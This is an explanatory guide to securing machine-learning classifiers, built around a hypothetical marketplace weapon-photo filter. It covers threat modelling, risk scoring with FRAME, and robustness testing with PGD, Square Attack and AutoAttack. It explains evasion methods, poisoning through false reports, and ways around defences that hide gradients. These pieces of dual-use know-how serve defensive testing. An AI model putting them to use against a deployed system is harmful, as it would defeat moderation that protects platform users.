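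Mink and colleagues therefore recommend tools that take little effort, cost little and fit into existing pipelines, ideally by being built into popular libraries or platforms. They also suggest that blogs and podcasts about attacks link to the tools, because some practitioners hear about attacks only from those sources.

For now, they advise companies to start with lightweight monitoring, which doesn't change the model or its accuracy. But monitoring creates a privacy risk, because the marketplace would have to keep a record of what people upload, including photos it rejected, and a thief could steal that record.

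Developers can easily overestimate a protection that comes with a library. Many published defences worked against known attacks but failed once attackers adapted to them. Mink and colleagues want learning materials to state clearly when an attack is possible and what each defence can and cannot do. A label for an adversarially trained version of the marketplace's filter might read: "Trained against changes of up to 3% in each pixel's brightness. Not tested against cropping. No protection against false reports or copying through the API."

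### Results as decisions

One machine-learning engineer told Kumar and colleagues that probably no system is immune to attack, but that an engineer needs to know a system's expected performance, how it might fail and the worst possible outcome. A single robustness score gives only part of this information. Mink and colleagues ask for reports in plain language with follow-up steps, though they add that research had not yet explored how to communicate these risks clearly.

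Suppose the marketplace's filter catches 61% of knife photos when testers attack it. A manager can't do much with that number alone. A more useful report would state that the testers got 39 of 100 knives listed and that hiding the filter's confidence scores cut this to 22. It would add that hiding the scores would take away feedback that honest sellers use to fix rejected photos, and that the head of moderation should decide by the end of the month whether to do it.

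The report also has to show how hard the testers tried, because 39 successes with five attempts per photo are much more worrying than 39 with five thousand. It shouldn't present the success rate as the risk, because risk depends on both the harm an attack would do and how likely it is, as Kumar and colleagues point out. A test on a hundred photos doesn't show how many sellers will ever try the attack.

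### The precedent of cryptographic libraries

Cryptographic libraries, which give programmers ready-made functions for encryption, had similar problems earlier. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of more than 11,000 Android apps that used cryptography, nearly 90% of which contained at least one of six common errors. To find out how much the design of libraries was to blame, the researchers asked 256 Python developers to write code for tasks such as generating a key and encrypting data. They assigned each developer to one of five libraries, three of which claimed to be easy to use.

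With some caveats, the simpler libraries led to more secure code because developers had fewer chances to choose a bad setting. But even with simple libraries, poor documentation and missing code examples made it hard to write working code, let alone secure code. Participants rated PyCrypto, a complex library with fairly good documentation, as significantly more usable than Keyczar, a simple one with poor documentation. Good examples helped people get complex libraries working but did not make their code secure. Other problems came from tasks that the libraries barely supported, such as storing a key safely.

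In about 20% of the working solutions, the developer wrongly believed the code was secure. These developers had reason to be careful, since the instructions described users in dangerous places whose devices might be confiscated and hacked.

An attack library could produce the same false confidence. A marketplace developer might copy an example attack, run it with unsuitable settings, see no failures and conclude that the classifier is robust. The example could guard against this by first running the attack on a deliberately weak model, where it should succeed.

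### Teaching or safe defaults

People who want better tools disagree about how much a developer should have to understand. Mink and colleagues want introductory machine-learning courses to cover attacks and defences, and the professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues often suggested training for engineers. But many of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted protections they could simply import. A company can provide both training and importable protections, as Mink and colleagues recommend, but a small team building a tool may have to choose between a better explanation and a better default setting.

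Developers often forget protections that they have to add themselves. Acar and colleagues cite a comparison of two web applications built to the same specification with different frameworks. The frameworks' automatic protections improved security, while developers readily neglected the manual ones. A default protection also reaches people who never look for it, so it can work even when no client or manager has asked for protection.

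The marketplace's API could return only a category unless the team turned on confidence scores. It could also log and limit repeated uploads from the first day, and an attack test could run before every release. These defaults would fill much of the gap in measurement and monitoring if someone reads the results. They would also limit the damage from false beliefs about break-ins and leaks, though they wouldn't correct those beliefs.

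The designers of an encryption library can pick a default key length that suits nearly everyone, but the designers of a library that protects models can't decide how many honest listings the marketplace should block to stop one knife from being listed, or know that its report button feeds the training data. A default can even strengthen a misconception if a developer who has installed a protective package trusts it the way others trust the firewall.

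Teaching can correct beliefs about access, leaks and motives. It can also help developers tell an attack from an accident, see which existing steps protect them, and recognise an attack route that no tool designer foresaw. The cryptography experiment offers some support for teaching, since participants with a security background were more likely to write secure code, whereas Python experience made no significant difference. But people with a security background may differ in other ways, and gaining that background takes longer than completing a tutorial.

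The direct evidence on teaching is limited. In a study by Kakkad and colleagues, 15 students attacked models that retrained on what users typed, with 15 minutes for each hacking exercise. Afterwards, more students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. But the study had no comparison group, and its recruitment posters had asked for security enthusiasts. Rejecting that statement also doesn't show that a student can find an attack on a new system.

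In the poisoning exercise, the student played an impostor employee who had built the chatbot and had access to its training data, but carried out the attack through the chatbot on the shop's website. A student could succeed and still believe that poisoning requires an insider.

A trained developer still needs a tool to measure the model and logs to watch it, and may have no budget for either. Teaching and defaults can't make separate teams talk to each other or stop a defence from reducing accuracy. A manager has to assign the work and accept the lower accuracy. Legal duties may prompt managers to do so. Bieringer and colleagues found that several participants mentioned the EU's data protection law before the interviewers raised membership inference, and suggest that legislation could make companies more aware of attacks on models too.

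## Listing and ranking the attacks a system faces

A team can list and rank the attacks its system faces in four steps. It draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, marks the points where outsiders can read or change something, matches each point to known attacks, and ranks those attacks. Security engineers have long done this kind of threat modelling for ordinary software. The ranking guides what the team tests and pays to defend, so an attack that nobody lists will probably go untested.

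### Drawing the system

The usual drawing of a system is a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the four elements of a basic diagram: external entities (people or organisations outside the system), processes, data stores, and the data flows between them.

The marketplace's first attempt might show sellers uploading photos to the filter, outside programs querying it through the API, and users filing reports. Staff check the reports and add them to the training set, and a monthly training run uses that set to produce new weights.

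The arrows in this drawing are correct, but it omits the base model, which the team downloaded once, before launch, and nobody has dealt with since. To catch such omissions, the team can trace each data store and each model back to someone outside the company. The filter's weights lead back to the users who file reports, and also to the base model, its publisher, and whoever supplied the publisher's training images. That supplier could have planted a backdoor, even though the marketplace has never had any contact with them.

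A list of the parties involved helps with this check. Banerjee and colleagues name six: the hardware manufacturer, the owner of the platform the model runs on, the owner of the training data, the owner of the model, the people who send inputs, and the developers of third-party software. If one of them is missing from the diagram, the team should be able to explain why.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite research in which written descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete. A sentence beside each arrow in the diagram could state who sends what, and how often.

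The team then marks the drawing:

| Point | What outsiders can read | What outsiders can change | Attacks to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo upload | Whether the listing goes up | The whole photo | Evasion |
| Public API | Category and confidence score for any photo | Only the photo they send | Evasion guided by scores, model stealing, membership inference |
| Report button | Whether staff accept the report | Labels and photos in the training set | Poisoning, backdoor |
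| Base model download | The same public file | The publisher can change the file, and the data supplier can change training images | Malicious model file, backdoor, evasion prepared on the public copy |
| Training server and stored weights | Nothing without a break-in | Nothing without a break-in | Conventional attacks, which could open the way to the others |

To fill in the last column, the team needs to know what each attack requires. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) lists these requirements for the most-studied attacks. An attacker who flips labels needs to know the training data and be able to change its labels. Model stealing and membership inference require the ability to send inputs to the model and see its outputs. An attacker who plants a backdoor through training data also has to submit an input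 containing the trigger later.

Because of that last requirement, the team should look at combinations of points as well as single ones. A seller can plant a trigger through the report button and then use it through the upload page. A developer who reads the table one row at a time could miss this attack.

### Catalogues, categories and questions

Few developers know enough attacks to do the matching from memory. The best-known catalogue of attacks is MITRE's *ATLAS*. A team can go through its 16 tactics in order and consider how each would look to an attacker. Foundjem and colleagues describe the early ones. During reconnaissance, attackers search technical blogs, research papers and public development tools for clues about the target. Then they gather resources, which can include a ready-made attack library. After reading these two entries, someone at the marketplace would have reason to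 check whether the company's engineering blog names the base model.

A catalogue of past attacks is always somewhat out of date. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats, of which 26 came from *ATLAS*, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. Some were missing from *ATLAS*, such as model stealing through commercial language-model APIs. Foundjem and colleagues used an older version of *ATLAS*, so MITRE may have filled some of the gaps since.

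Microsoft's STRIDE method starts from categories of harm instead of known attacks. The name stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each element of the diagram, an analyst considers the categories that apply to that kind of element. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study of ordinary STRIDE which found that the method was relatively slow and that analysts missed threats.

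STRIDE-AI, by Mauri and Damiani, extends STRIDE to the assets specific to machine learning at each stage from data collection to deployment. For each asset, the analyst considers how it could fail and which security property, such as authenticity or integrity, the failure would violate. For example, the labels that come from user reports fail if they no longer match what the photos show. This violates their integrity, and an attacker could cause it by filing false reports. An analyst using ordinary STRIDE might think only of someone altering the database under "tampering" and miss this attack, because a false report arrives through the proper form and nobody alters it afterwards.

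Question lists, such as the one Microsoft publishes for machine-learning systems, need no special notation. A developer who has never heard of label flipping can still answer a question about who can influence the labels. But the answers depend on how well the questions fit the system, and developers may skip questions they don't understand.

Researchers have also built aids for developers with little security training. ThreatFinderAI, by von der Assen and colleagues, adds symbols for prompts, pre-trained models and other AI assets to the data flow diagram, then partly automates the matching using *ATLAS* and a similar collection, the OWASP AI Exchange. sAIfe, by Messas and colleagues, is a lighter method for developers of machine-learning applications. It has no tool of its own.

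There is little evidence on how well any of these aids work for their intended users. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025, screened 337 results and kept eight papers on threat modelling for AI systems. Six evaluated their method with a case study and one with a proof of concept. Only the sAIfe paper included a usability study.

### How FRAME calculates a risk score

After the matching, a team may have dozens of unranked attacks. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a tool that ranks them automatically from answers to a questionnaire. The user needs to know the technical details of the system being assessed but doesn't need to know about attacks.

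The questionnaire has 33 questions and deals with one type of attacker at a time, such as a seller or an employee. Eleven questions cover how much harm various outcomes would do. Another 18 cover conditions that help or hinder the attacker, such as how often the team retrains the model and what feedback users receive. The last four record the model's architecture, task, data type and field. ChatGPT rewords the questions to fit a description of the system. For a model that scores product reviews, for example, a general question about incorrect outputs became one about poor reviews ranked at the top.

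FRAME converts the answers about harm and conditions into numbers from 0 to 1. It has a fixed list of 78 attacks, many of them close variants of each other, and scores each one in four steps.

1. **Feasibility.** FRAME multiplies the answers for all the conditions that matter to the attack. It does this separately for the digital route (sending a file) and the physical route (placing an object in front of a camera). It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on that route gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
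2. **Past success.** FRAME looks up success rates in published experiments on similar systems. If it has no exact match, it relaxes the criteria in stages and gives closer matches more weight.
3. **Likelihood.** For each route, likelihood *L* is feasibility times past success. The two routes combine as 1 − (1 − *L*<sub>digital</sub>)(1 − *L*<sub>physical</sub>).
4. **Risk.** The score is 10 × likelihood × impact, with a maximum of 10.

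Shapira and colleagues' printed formula for impact multiplies (1 − severity) over all the outcomes an attack can cause, so a more severe outcome would lower the risk. They write that a more severe outcome raises the risk, and 1 minus that product would have this effect.

White-box attacks automatically get a score of zero unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings. Attacks that depend on confidence scores also get zero if nobody outside can see them.

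The rescaling in the first step makes scores hard to compare between systems, because the most feasible attack gets a 1 for feasibility even if the owners have made every attack difficult. Halving the feasibility of the easiest attack may also change its score very little, because the logarithm compresses the difference.

The success rates come from papers published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences. The language model GPT-4o extracted the details of each attack, and the researchers checked 50 random records by hand, finding an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers, so an image filter should have plenty of relevant records. But researchers mostly publish attacks that work, and 52% of the recorded attacks are white-box. FRAME separates white-box from black-box records when matching, but it has no records of unpublished experiments.

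### One score for the marketplace

Shapira and colleagues don't publish the numbers behind the answer options, the weights for looser matches, or the constant that keeps the logarithm defined at zero, so any score for the marketplace needs some assumptions. Suppose the attacker is a seller who uses the API's confidence scores to guide an evasion attack.

Four conditions, with scores in parentheses, determine the feasibility of this attack on the digital route. The filter uses no hand-built features, which might have hindered the seller (1). The marketplace does only basic checks on incoming photos (0.5). Sending a photo is very easy (1). Confidence scores are the second-highest of four levels of feedback, below full access to the model (2/3). The raw feasibility is 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 2/3 = 1/3. If no other attack has a higher value, this becomes 1 after rescaling.

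Suppose close matches in the dataset succeeded 80% of the time and looser matches 50%, and close matches count double. Past success is then (2 × 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.7. The team rates a wrong answer on a photo of the attacker's choice as a "high" harm, the second-highest of five levels, which counts as 0.8. Without the physical route, the score is 10 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6.

If someone on the team had ticked "very high" instead, the score would be 7.0, and with "medium" it would be 4.2. Shapira and colleagues report scores to three decimals, such as 7.48 and 7.229 for the top two attacks on an image-ranking system. One person's choice between two adjacent boxes can easily change a score by more than the 0.25 separating those attacks. The top attack also scored 7.48 for an email malware filter, and 5.984 for two other systems that rank text. Since 5.984 is exactly 80% of 7.48, a one-step difference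 in a single answer would explain the lower score, though the answers are confidential.

A team can check how precise its ranking is by having two people fill in the questionnaire separately. If the two rankings order the attacks differently, the attacks that swapped places are effectively tied, and the team can report them as one group.

If the marketplace stops showing confidence scores, the rules set this attack's risk to zero. The list still includes another entry, for evasion that uses only the category. A manager who saw only the first entry might conclude that hiding the scores had solved the problem.

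The published method for updating scores after a defence is also too optimistic. When a team adds adversarial training, FRAME multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against the retrained models, so a score of 6.0 and a new success rate of 30% give 1.8. But the old score already includes a success rate, so the new score includes two. If adversarial training cut the success rate at the marketplace from 70% to 30%, replacing the old rate with the new one would give a score of 2.4, while the published formula gives about 1.7.

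### How FRAME did in its evaluation

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including the email filter and a traffic controller for mobile networks. Developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, and in all six cases they then agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the biggest risks. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning, rating together, gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy.

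The system closest to the marketplace picks the best product photo from those uploaded by competing sellers, and the attacker in the test was a seller. FRAME ranked two kinds of evasion highest, followed by poisoning at 4.694, model stealing at 2.682 and membership inference at 1.51. The specialists gave this ranking 8 out of 10 and judged that it covered privacy only partially, which didn't trouble the owners because privacy was their lowest priority.

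All the raters saw FRAME's answer before giving their own, which made it easy to agree. In a stronger test, the specialists would have ranked the attacks first, or FRAME's list would have been mixed with one from a simple checklist. Nobody carried out the attacks to see whether the highest-scoring ones worked best. The evaluation does show that people who know these systems find the output reasonable, which matters for a tool meant for non-specialists.

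The specialists also suggested asking how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring can catch an attacker who sends many. Without this question, an attack that takes fifty thousand uploads can look as feasible as one that takes four.

### Three methods at a small company

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested threat-modelling methods on a small company's system that uses generative AI. The system reads customers' emails and attachments with the help of language models and writes market reports for those customers. Its diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities. The researchers applied three methods to the parts that use language models: ThreatFinderAI, ADMIn (which sorts attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input) and a framework for AI offered as a cloud service.

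They compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks drawn up by security practitioners. Nine of its ten categories applied to the system. ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each covered four: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning, and excessive use of computing resources. The cloud framework covered all of these except prompt injection, a serious omission for software that reads email from strangers.

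None of the methods covered the other five categories, which include weaknesses in third-party components, unsafe handling of the model's output, and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it should have). ThreatFinderAI has a symbol for pre-trained models, but none of the three methods has explicit elements for suppliers' components such as libraries. The researchers counted a category as covered only when the match was clear, so a more generous reader might have counted more. Even so, all three results left out supplier risks, much as the marketplace's first drawing left out the base model.

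Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the three analyses and rated each method on seven aspects, including usefulness and effort. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average on every aspect. The developers hadn't used any of the methods, so their ratings of effort are guesses based on the report. ADMIn may have scored lower because one of its three targets is the model, and this company rents its models from a supplier.

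The developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". Before adopting a method, they wanted templates or checklists, short training sessions, clear ownership, and a connection to the ticketing system where they already track their work. With that connection, they would not have to remember a separate document listing the threats.

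### Do academic threat models exaggerate?

A team that ranks attacks by published results adopts the researchers' assumptions about attackers. To examine those assumptions, Grosse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could read or change the data and models in a current project. They then compared the answers with the access that published attacks require.

All six attacks studied in the survey were relevant in practice, but researchers often overestimated what attackers could do. Papers on poisoning and backdoors assumed control over an unrealistic share of the training data, and papers on black-box evasion and model stealing assumed an unrealistic number of queries. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or do neither. Because the participants described access to their systems rather than attacks on them, the survey can't show which systems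 an attacker could have fooled.

Apruzzese and colleagues make the objection more sharply in the title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to an input raises the model's error fastest, and computing it requires the model's weights. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team, from industry and academia, could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack.

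*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes simple changes made without gradients or queries as the most practical attacks on programs that detect network intruders. The paper's reasons are that attackers don't have the model's weights, outsiders aren't supposed to query these systems, and the features of network traffic depend on each other, so an attacker can't change one freely.

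A case in the *ATLAS* catalogue is good evidence that an attack can work, but weaker evidence that anyone will attempt it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from that catalogue. In some cases, academics attacked a real or realistic system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. In others, a real attacker with the stated motive would not have achieved their goal.

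Defenders of the research have several replies. Grosse and colleagues themselves point out that some attacks work with small budgets, so practical systems aren't safe just because many papers make generous assumptions. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best one each time, which is much the same strategy as a gradient attack. The paper assumes this similarity without demonstrating it, and a random search may need many more attempts. Evtimov and colleagues also stress that computed adversarial examples are only one of the attacker's options.

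The lack of recorded gradient attacks is also hard to interpret, because so few companies monitor for attacks and an attacker who computed a gradient would leave behind an ordinary-looking photo.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both expect attackers to use easy methods where those work. A ranking therefore depends on whether easy methods are available against the system in question. The marketplace invites outsiders to query its filter, and a seller can change a photo almost at will, so two of the three reasons for doubt about network intrusion attacks don't apply here. The third applies in part, because the filter's weights are private, but anyone can download the base model and compute gradients on that.

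The team should work out what share of the training data an attacker could control in the category the attacker would care about, since the overall share can make a targeted attack look harmless. Suppose the marketplace receives 4,000 usable reports a month and adds them to a training set of 200,000 photos. If five accounts file 20 false reports each, those 100 reports make up 0.05% of the training set, far less than the share assumed in most published poisoning attacks. But they make up 2.5% of the month's reports, and if they are all among only 300 reports that show knives, they supply a third of the new knife labels.

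### The marketplace's ranked list

The table shows how the objection changes the order. The earlier ranks are for an attacker who knows the weights, controls a tenth of the training data and can send unlimited queries. The new ranks are judgements based on the access, effort and motive each attack needs at the marketplace.

| Rank | Attack | Earlier rank | Reason for the new rank | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
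| 1 | Simple evasion by cropping, covering or re-photographing an item | 5 | Needs one seller account and no expertise | Test the filter on 100 partly hidden weapons |
| 2 | Poisoning through false reports | 2 | Needs only a few accounts, which may control many labels in one category | Count the labels that each account supplied last month |
| 3 | Malicious code in the base model's file | Not listed | Could expose the training server, and is cheap to check for | Check the file before anyone loads it again |
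| 4 | Backdoor in the base model | 3 | Serious and hard to notice, but the publisher has no known motive | Record who published the model and what they trained it on |
| 5 | Model stealing through the API | 4 | Needs many queries, which the team can limit | Set a daily limit for each account |
| 6 | Evasion computed with gradients | 1 | Needs expertise, and the attacker has only the base model to work on | Confirm that the filter's weights are private |
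| 7 | Membership inference | 6 | Most training photos come from public listings | Review if the team starts to train on private photos |

Computed evasion drops from first place to sixth. It came first under generous assumptions because in papers it tends to succeed more often than cropping, but a seller who can get a knife listed by covering the blade has no reason to learn the mathematics. If the team later fixes the filter's weakness to simple changes, computed evasion becomes more attractive and should move up.

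Poisoning stays second because the team doesn't yet know how many labels one person could control. If the team finds that staff accept at most two reports per account each month, poisoning could fall below model stealing. With a limit of 100 API queries a day per account, a competitor would need 500 days to send 50,000 photos, or 50 days with ten accounts. That might still be worthwhile, so a limit would slow copying but not rule it out.

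The earlier ranking omitted the malicious file because none of FRAME's 78 attacks is of this kind. A reasonable team might rank it first, since one bad file could give an attacker control of the whole server. It is third here because the team has already loaded the file and seen no sign of trouble, though a careful attacker would leave few signs.

Seven lines are about as many as a small team can keep up with. FRAME's full list for four types of attacker would have 312 scores, many for variants that call for the same defence. The team can merge variants that need the same next step, as this table does for every form of simple evasion. A list is too long to act on if most lines have no owner, or if it doesn't change between reviews. Each line here should become a ticket with a name and a date, as the developers at the small company wanted.

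The team should also record briefly which attacks it left out, why, and what change would put each one back on the list. For example, prompt injection is off the list because the marketplace has no language model. It should go back on as soon as someone proposes an assistant that reads sellers' descriptions.

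## Testing a classifier with attack libraries

A team can use an attack library to measure how well its classifier withstands the evasion attacks on its ranked list. The team decides what the attacker may change and by how much, connects the model to the library, chooses attacks that match the attacker's access, runs them, and reports how many inputs the model still gets right. Mistakes at these steps often produce no error message, and most make the model look more robust than it is.

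Attack libraries are mainly useful for computed changes. These ranked only sixth on the marketplace's list, well behind simple tricks such as cropping, but the team can easily try them because it has the filter's weights, which a seller does not.

### What the attacker may change

Libraries usually limit how far the attacker's image can be from the original. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) writes this limit as *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ ε. Here *x* is the original photo, *z* is any valid image the attacker may turn it into, *d* measures the distance between the two, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed.

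The choice of *d* determines which changes count as small. ℓ<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any single pixel value, so limiting it still lets the attacker alter the whole photo slightly. ℓ<sub>0</sub> counts the values that changed, so limiting it still lets the attacker repaint a few pixels completely. ℓ<sub>1</sub> adds up the sizes of all the changes, and ℓ<sub>2</sub> is ordinary straight-line distance. A common limit is ℓ<sub>∞</sub> with ε = 8/255, which lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range.

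None of these distances works for a seller who crops a photo, because cropping changes most pixels a great deal. An ε large enough to allow cropping would also let the attacker replace the knife with a harmless object. The marketplace therefore needs its separate cropping test, whatever the library's results.

### Connecting the model

The developer writes a wrapper, a short piece of code that the library uses to send photos to the model and read its outputs. Many attacks also need gradients, which the library can compute only if the wrapper gives it access to the weights.

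Developers can easily get the scale of the inputs wrong. Suppose the filter expects pixel values from 0 to 255, but the developer sets ε to 8/255 as if they ran from 0 to 1. The attack can then change each value by at most about 0.03 instead of 8, so it will almost always fail. The opposite mistake, an ε of 8 on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attack replace the photo entirely. Measuring the largest pixel change in the altered photos catches both mistakes.

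The developer should also run unaltered photos through the wrapper. If the filter normally classifies 94% of them correctly but only 71% through the wrapper, some preparation step, such as resizing, is probably missing or applied twice. The wrapper should include everything the live system does to a photo. If the marketplace compresses uploads before screening them, an attack on the uncompressed photo tests a different system from the live one.

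### The projected-gradient attack

The usual first attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard test. For the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> distance, it repeats this update:

*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *P*( *x*<sub>*k*</sub> + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>, *y*)) )

- *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the photo after *k* steps. The starting point *x*<sub>0</sub> is the original photo, sometimes with a small random change.
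- *y* is the correct category, and *L* is the loss, which rises as the model assigns *y* a lower probability.
- ∇*L* is the gradient. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased.
- "sign" replaces each of those rates with +1, −1 or 0, keeping only the direction.
- α (alpha) is the step size.
- *P* is the projection. It moves any pixel value that has gone too far back to the nearest one within the limits.

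Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, the step size is 2 and the limit is 8. If more brightness keeps raising the loss, the first four steps take the pixel to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The attack updates all the pixels this way at each step, and it succeeds when the model's top category is no longer *y*.

An older attack makes one jump of the full size ε. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), many small steps with random starting points work much better, especially on models trained to be robust. The gradient changes as the photo changes, so a direction that helped at the start may no longer help partway through.

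### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker who has only the marketplace's API can't compute the filter's gradient. Square Attack doesn't need the gradient. It makes a random change to the image, checks the confidence scores, and keeps the change if the scores moved closer to a misclassification. Croce and Hein ran it with a limit of 5,000 queries per image.

Square Attack has been compared with gradient attacks on many published models. One was an adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures. The model classified 53.1% of the pictures correctly under Square Attack and 44.3% under the best gradient attack, so access to the weights lowered accuracy by about nine more percentage points. On nine models that read handwritten digits, however, Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack in the comparison.

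With a limit of 100 API queries a day, a seller with one account would need 50 days to make 5,000 queries for one photo. The team should therefore report results for query-only attacks separately, with the number of queries. To imitate an attacker who downloads the public base model, the team can also run PGD on that model and send the altered photos to the real filter.

### Calculating robust accuracy

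Robust accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the attack can't break within the stated limits. If the team runs several attacks, an input counts as broken when any of them succeeds. Inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack also count as failures, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

Robust accuracy should ideally measure the share of inputs for which no harmful change exists within the limits. An attack may miss some harmful changes, so the measured figure is an upper bound on that share. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation. Readers can't interpret the percentage unless the report states the distance, ε, the attack, the number of steps and the step size.

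### Four tools for different users

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks for evasion, poisoning, model stealing and inference about training data. It works with all the popular machine-learning frameworks and with images, tables, audio and video. Foolbox is a Python library for evasion attacks. With either library, the developer has to write code and choose sensible settings, and usually turns the resulting altered inputs into a report.

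Microsoft released Counterfit, a command-line tool, in 2021 after building it for its own red team. Microsoft describes it as an automation layer that sits over frameworks such as ART and TextAttack and hides a model's internal workings so that security professionals can concentrate on the assessment. It also logs data about the attacks, which can help users understand why a model failed, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021).

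HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit (ART), gives people who test AI models for the US Department of Defense a selection of ART's methods. It uses a common set of formats so that its results are compatible with the department's other testing tools.

| Tool | How the user works | Expertise it assumes | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Python code | Machine learning, and enough knowledge of attacks to choose settings | Altered inputs and metrics, for the user's own report |
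| Foolbox | Python code | Much the same | Altered inputs, for the user's own report |
| Counterfit | Command line | Security testing, with little need to know the model's internals | Logs of the attacks |
| HEART | Python code, or a web application that needs little code | Test engineering, with tutorials for people new to AI security | Results with metadata for quality assurance |

A marketplace developer who already works in PyTorch could start with either Python library, after checking that someone still maintains it. Counterfit would suit a security analyst better. But when an attack fails for a technical reason, the clearest evidence is usually in the gradients or losses, so an analyst who never looks at them may not notice.

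### Hidden gradients

Researchers have often made this mistake themselves. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers who know the model's weights. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, though changes to the input that fool the model still existed. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

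Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence can hide gradients, and a way round each.

**Shattered gradients** occur when an operation has no useful derivative, as with rounding or JPEG compression. The attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, which uses the real operation to compute the model's output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If the operation barely changes the photo, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the operation left the photo unchanged.

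**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that add randomness, such as a random rotation before classification. Each gradient then reflects only one rotation, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** often come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in. Over many rounds, the gradient can become extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can avoid this by searching over a different set of variables, chosen so that the images generated from them pass through the loop unchanged. The attacker then doesn't need to compute the gradient through the loop.

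The paper also lists five signs that gradients may be hidden:

1. A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
2. A query-only attack does better than one that uses the weights, although an attacker with the weights could also send queries.
3. An attack with no limit on the change fails on some inputs. It should always succeed, since it could turn the photo into a picture of something else.
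4. Random changes find errors where the gradient attack finds none.
5. Raising ε doesn't raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that these signs can miss some cases. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training passed the tests, and the model kept 47% accuracy under attack.

A very confident classifier can also hide its gradients, even if nobody designed it to. When the probability of the correct category is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published model by dividing its raw scores (the numbers it converts into probabilities) by a constant. This restored the gradient without changing which category came first, and PGD then fooled the model on many more images.

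### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make tests depend less on the tester's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth is Square Attack.

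One version of PGD uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a ratio that overconfidence doesn't affect:

DLR = −(*z*<sub>*y*</sub> − *z*<sub>other</sub>) / (*z*<sub>1st</sub> − *z*<sub>3rd</sub>)

Here *z*<sub>*y*</sub> is the raw score of the correct category, *z*<sub>other</sub> is the highest score among the wrong ones, and *z*<sub>1st</sub> and *z*<sub>3rd</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Suppose the filter scores a knife photo 8 for "weapon", 5 for "kitchenware" and 2 for "toy". DLR is then −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or −0.5. If all the scores were a thousand times larger, the probability of "weapon" would round to 1 and the ordinary gradient would vanish, but DLR would still be −0.5. DLR becomes positive only when the filter chooses a wrong category.

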